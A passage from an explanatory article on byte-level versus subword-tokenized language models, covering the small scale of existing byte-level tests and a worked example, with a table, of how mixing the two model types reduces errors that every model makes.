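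The lack of large-scale tests matters more. BLT, Bolmo, EvaByte and Aleph Alpha's models have at most about eight billion parameters, roughly a fifteenth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. HKUNLP trained EvaByte on 1.5 trillion bytes, equivalent to about 340 billion subword tokens in English. A developer planning a much larger training run would have to assume that the advantages of bytes continue at that scale, but some have already changed with model size. For instance, SOMBRERO's lead over H-Net disappeared in larger models.

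### One adopter or all of them

If one developer switched to bytes, the available models would be more varied. Its model could correctly answer spelling questions that subword models get wrong, and subword models could still handle inputs that are difficult for byte-level models. If every developer switched, people could no longer use one kind of model to catch the other's errors.

Suppose there are five developers with one model each. All five models fail on 5% of inputs whatever they read. Subword models also fail on another 2%, perhaps because tokens hide spelling, and byte-level models on a different 0.5%, perhaps because of the way UTF-8 encodes some scripts. The example leaves out failures specific to one vocabulary, since these rarely coincide. For two models picked at random, the chance that both are wrong is

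5% + 2% × (share of pairs with two subword models) + 0.5% × (share of pairs with two byte-level models).

| Byte-level models | Two random models both wrong | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 1 | 6.20% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5.65% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 5.35% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 5.30% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 5.50% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The first developer's switch to a byte-level model reduces the share of inputs that all five models get wrong from 7% to 5%. The last developer's switch raises it to 5.5%, because no subword model remains to get the inputs right that byte-level models get wrong. A majority vote improves only when the third developer switches. With these numbers, five byte-level models are better than five subword models, but they would be worse if byte-level failures were more common than subword ones.

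How many developers switch to bytes probably depends on how much they would gain. If bytes mainly help with spelling or with languages such as German, a few specialised developers may adopt them, which would add variety among models. If Cartesia's savings hold for the largest models, a company that kept its tokenizer would pay several times as much to train an equally good model, and competition would push nearly everyone to switch. The older open subword models would still be available, and people could check newer models against them until their knowledge became too outdated.
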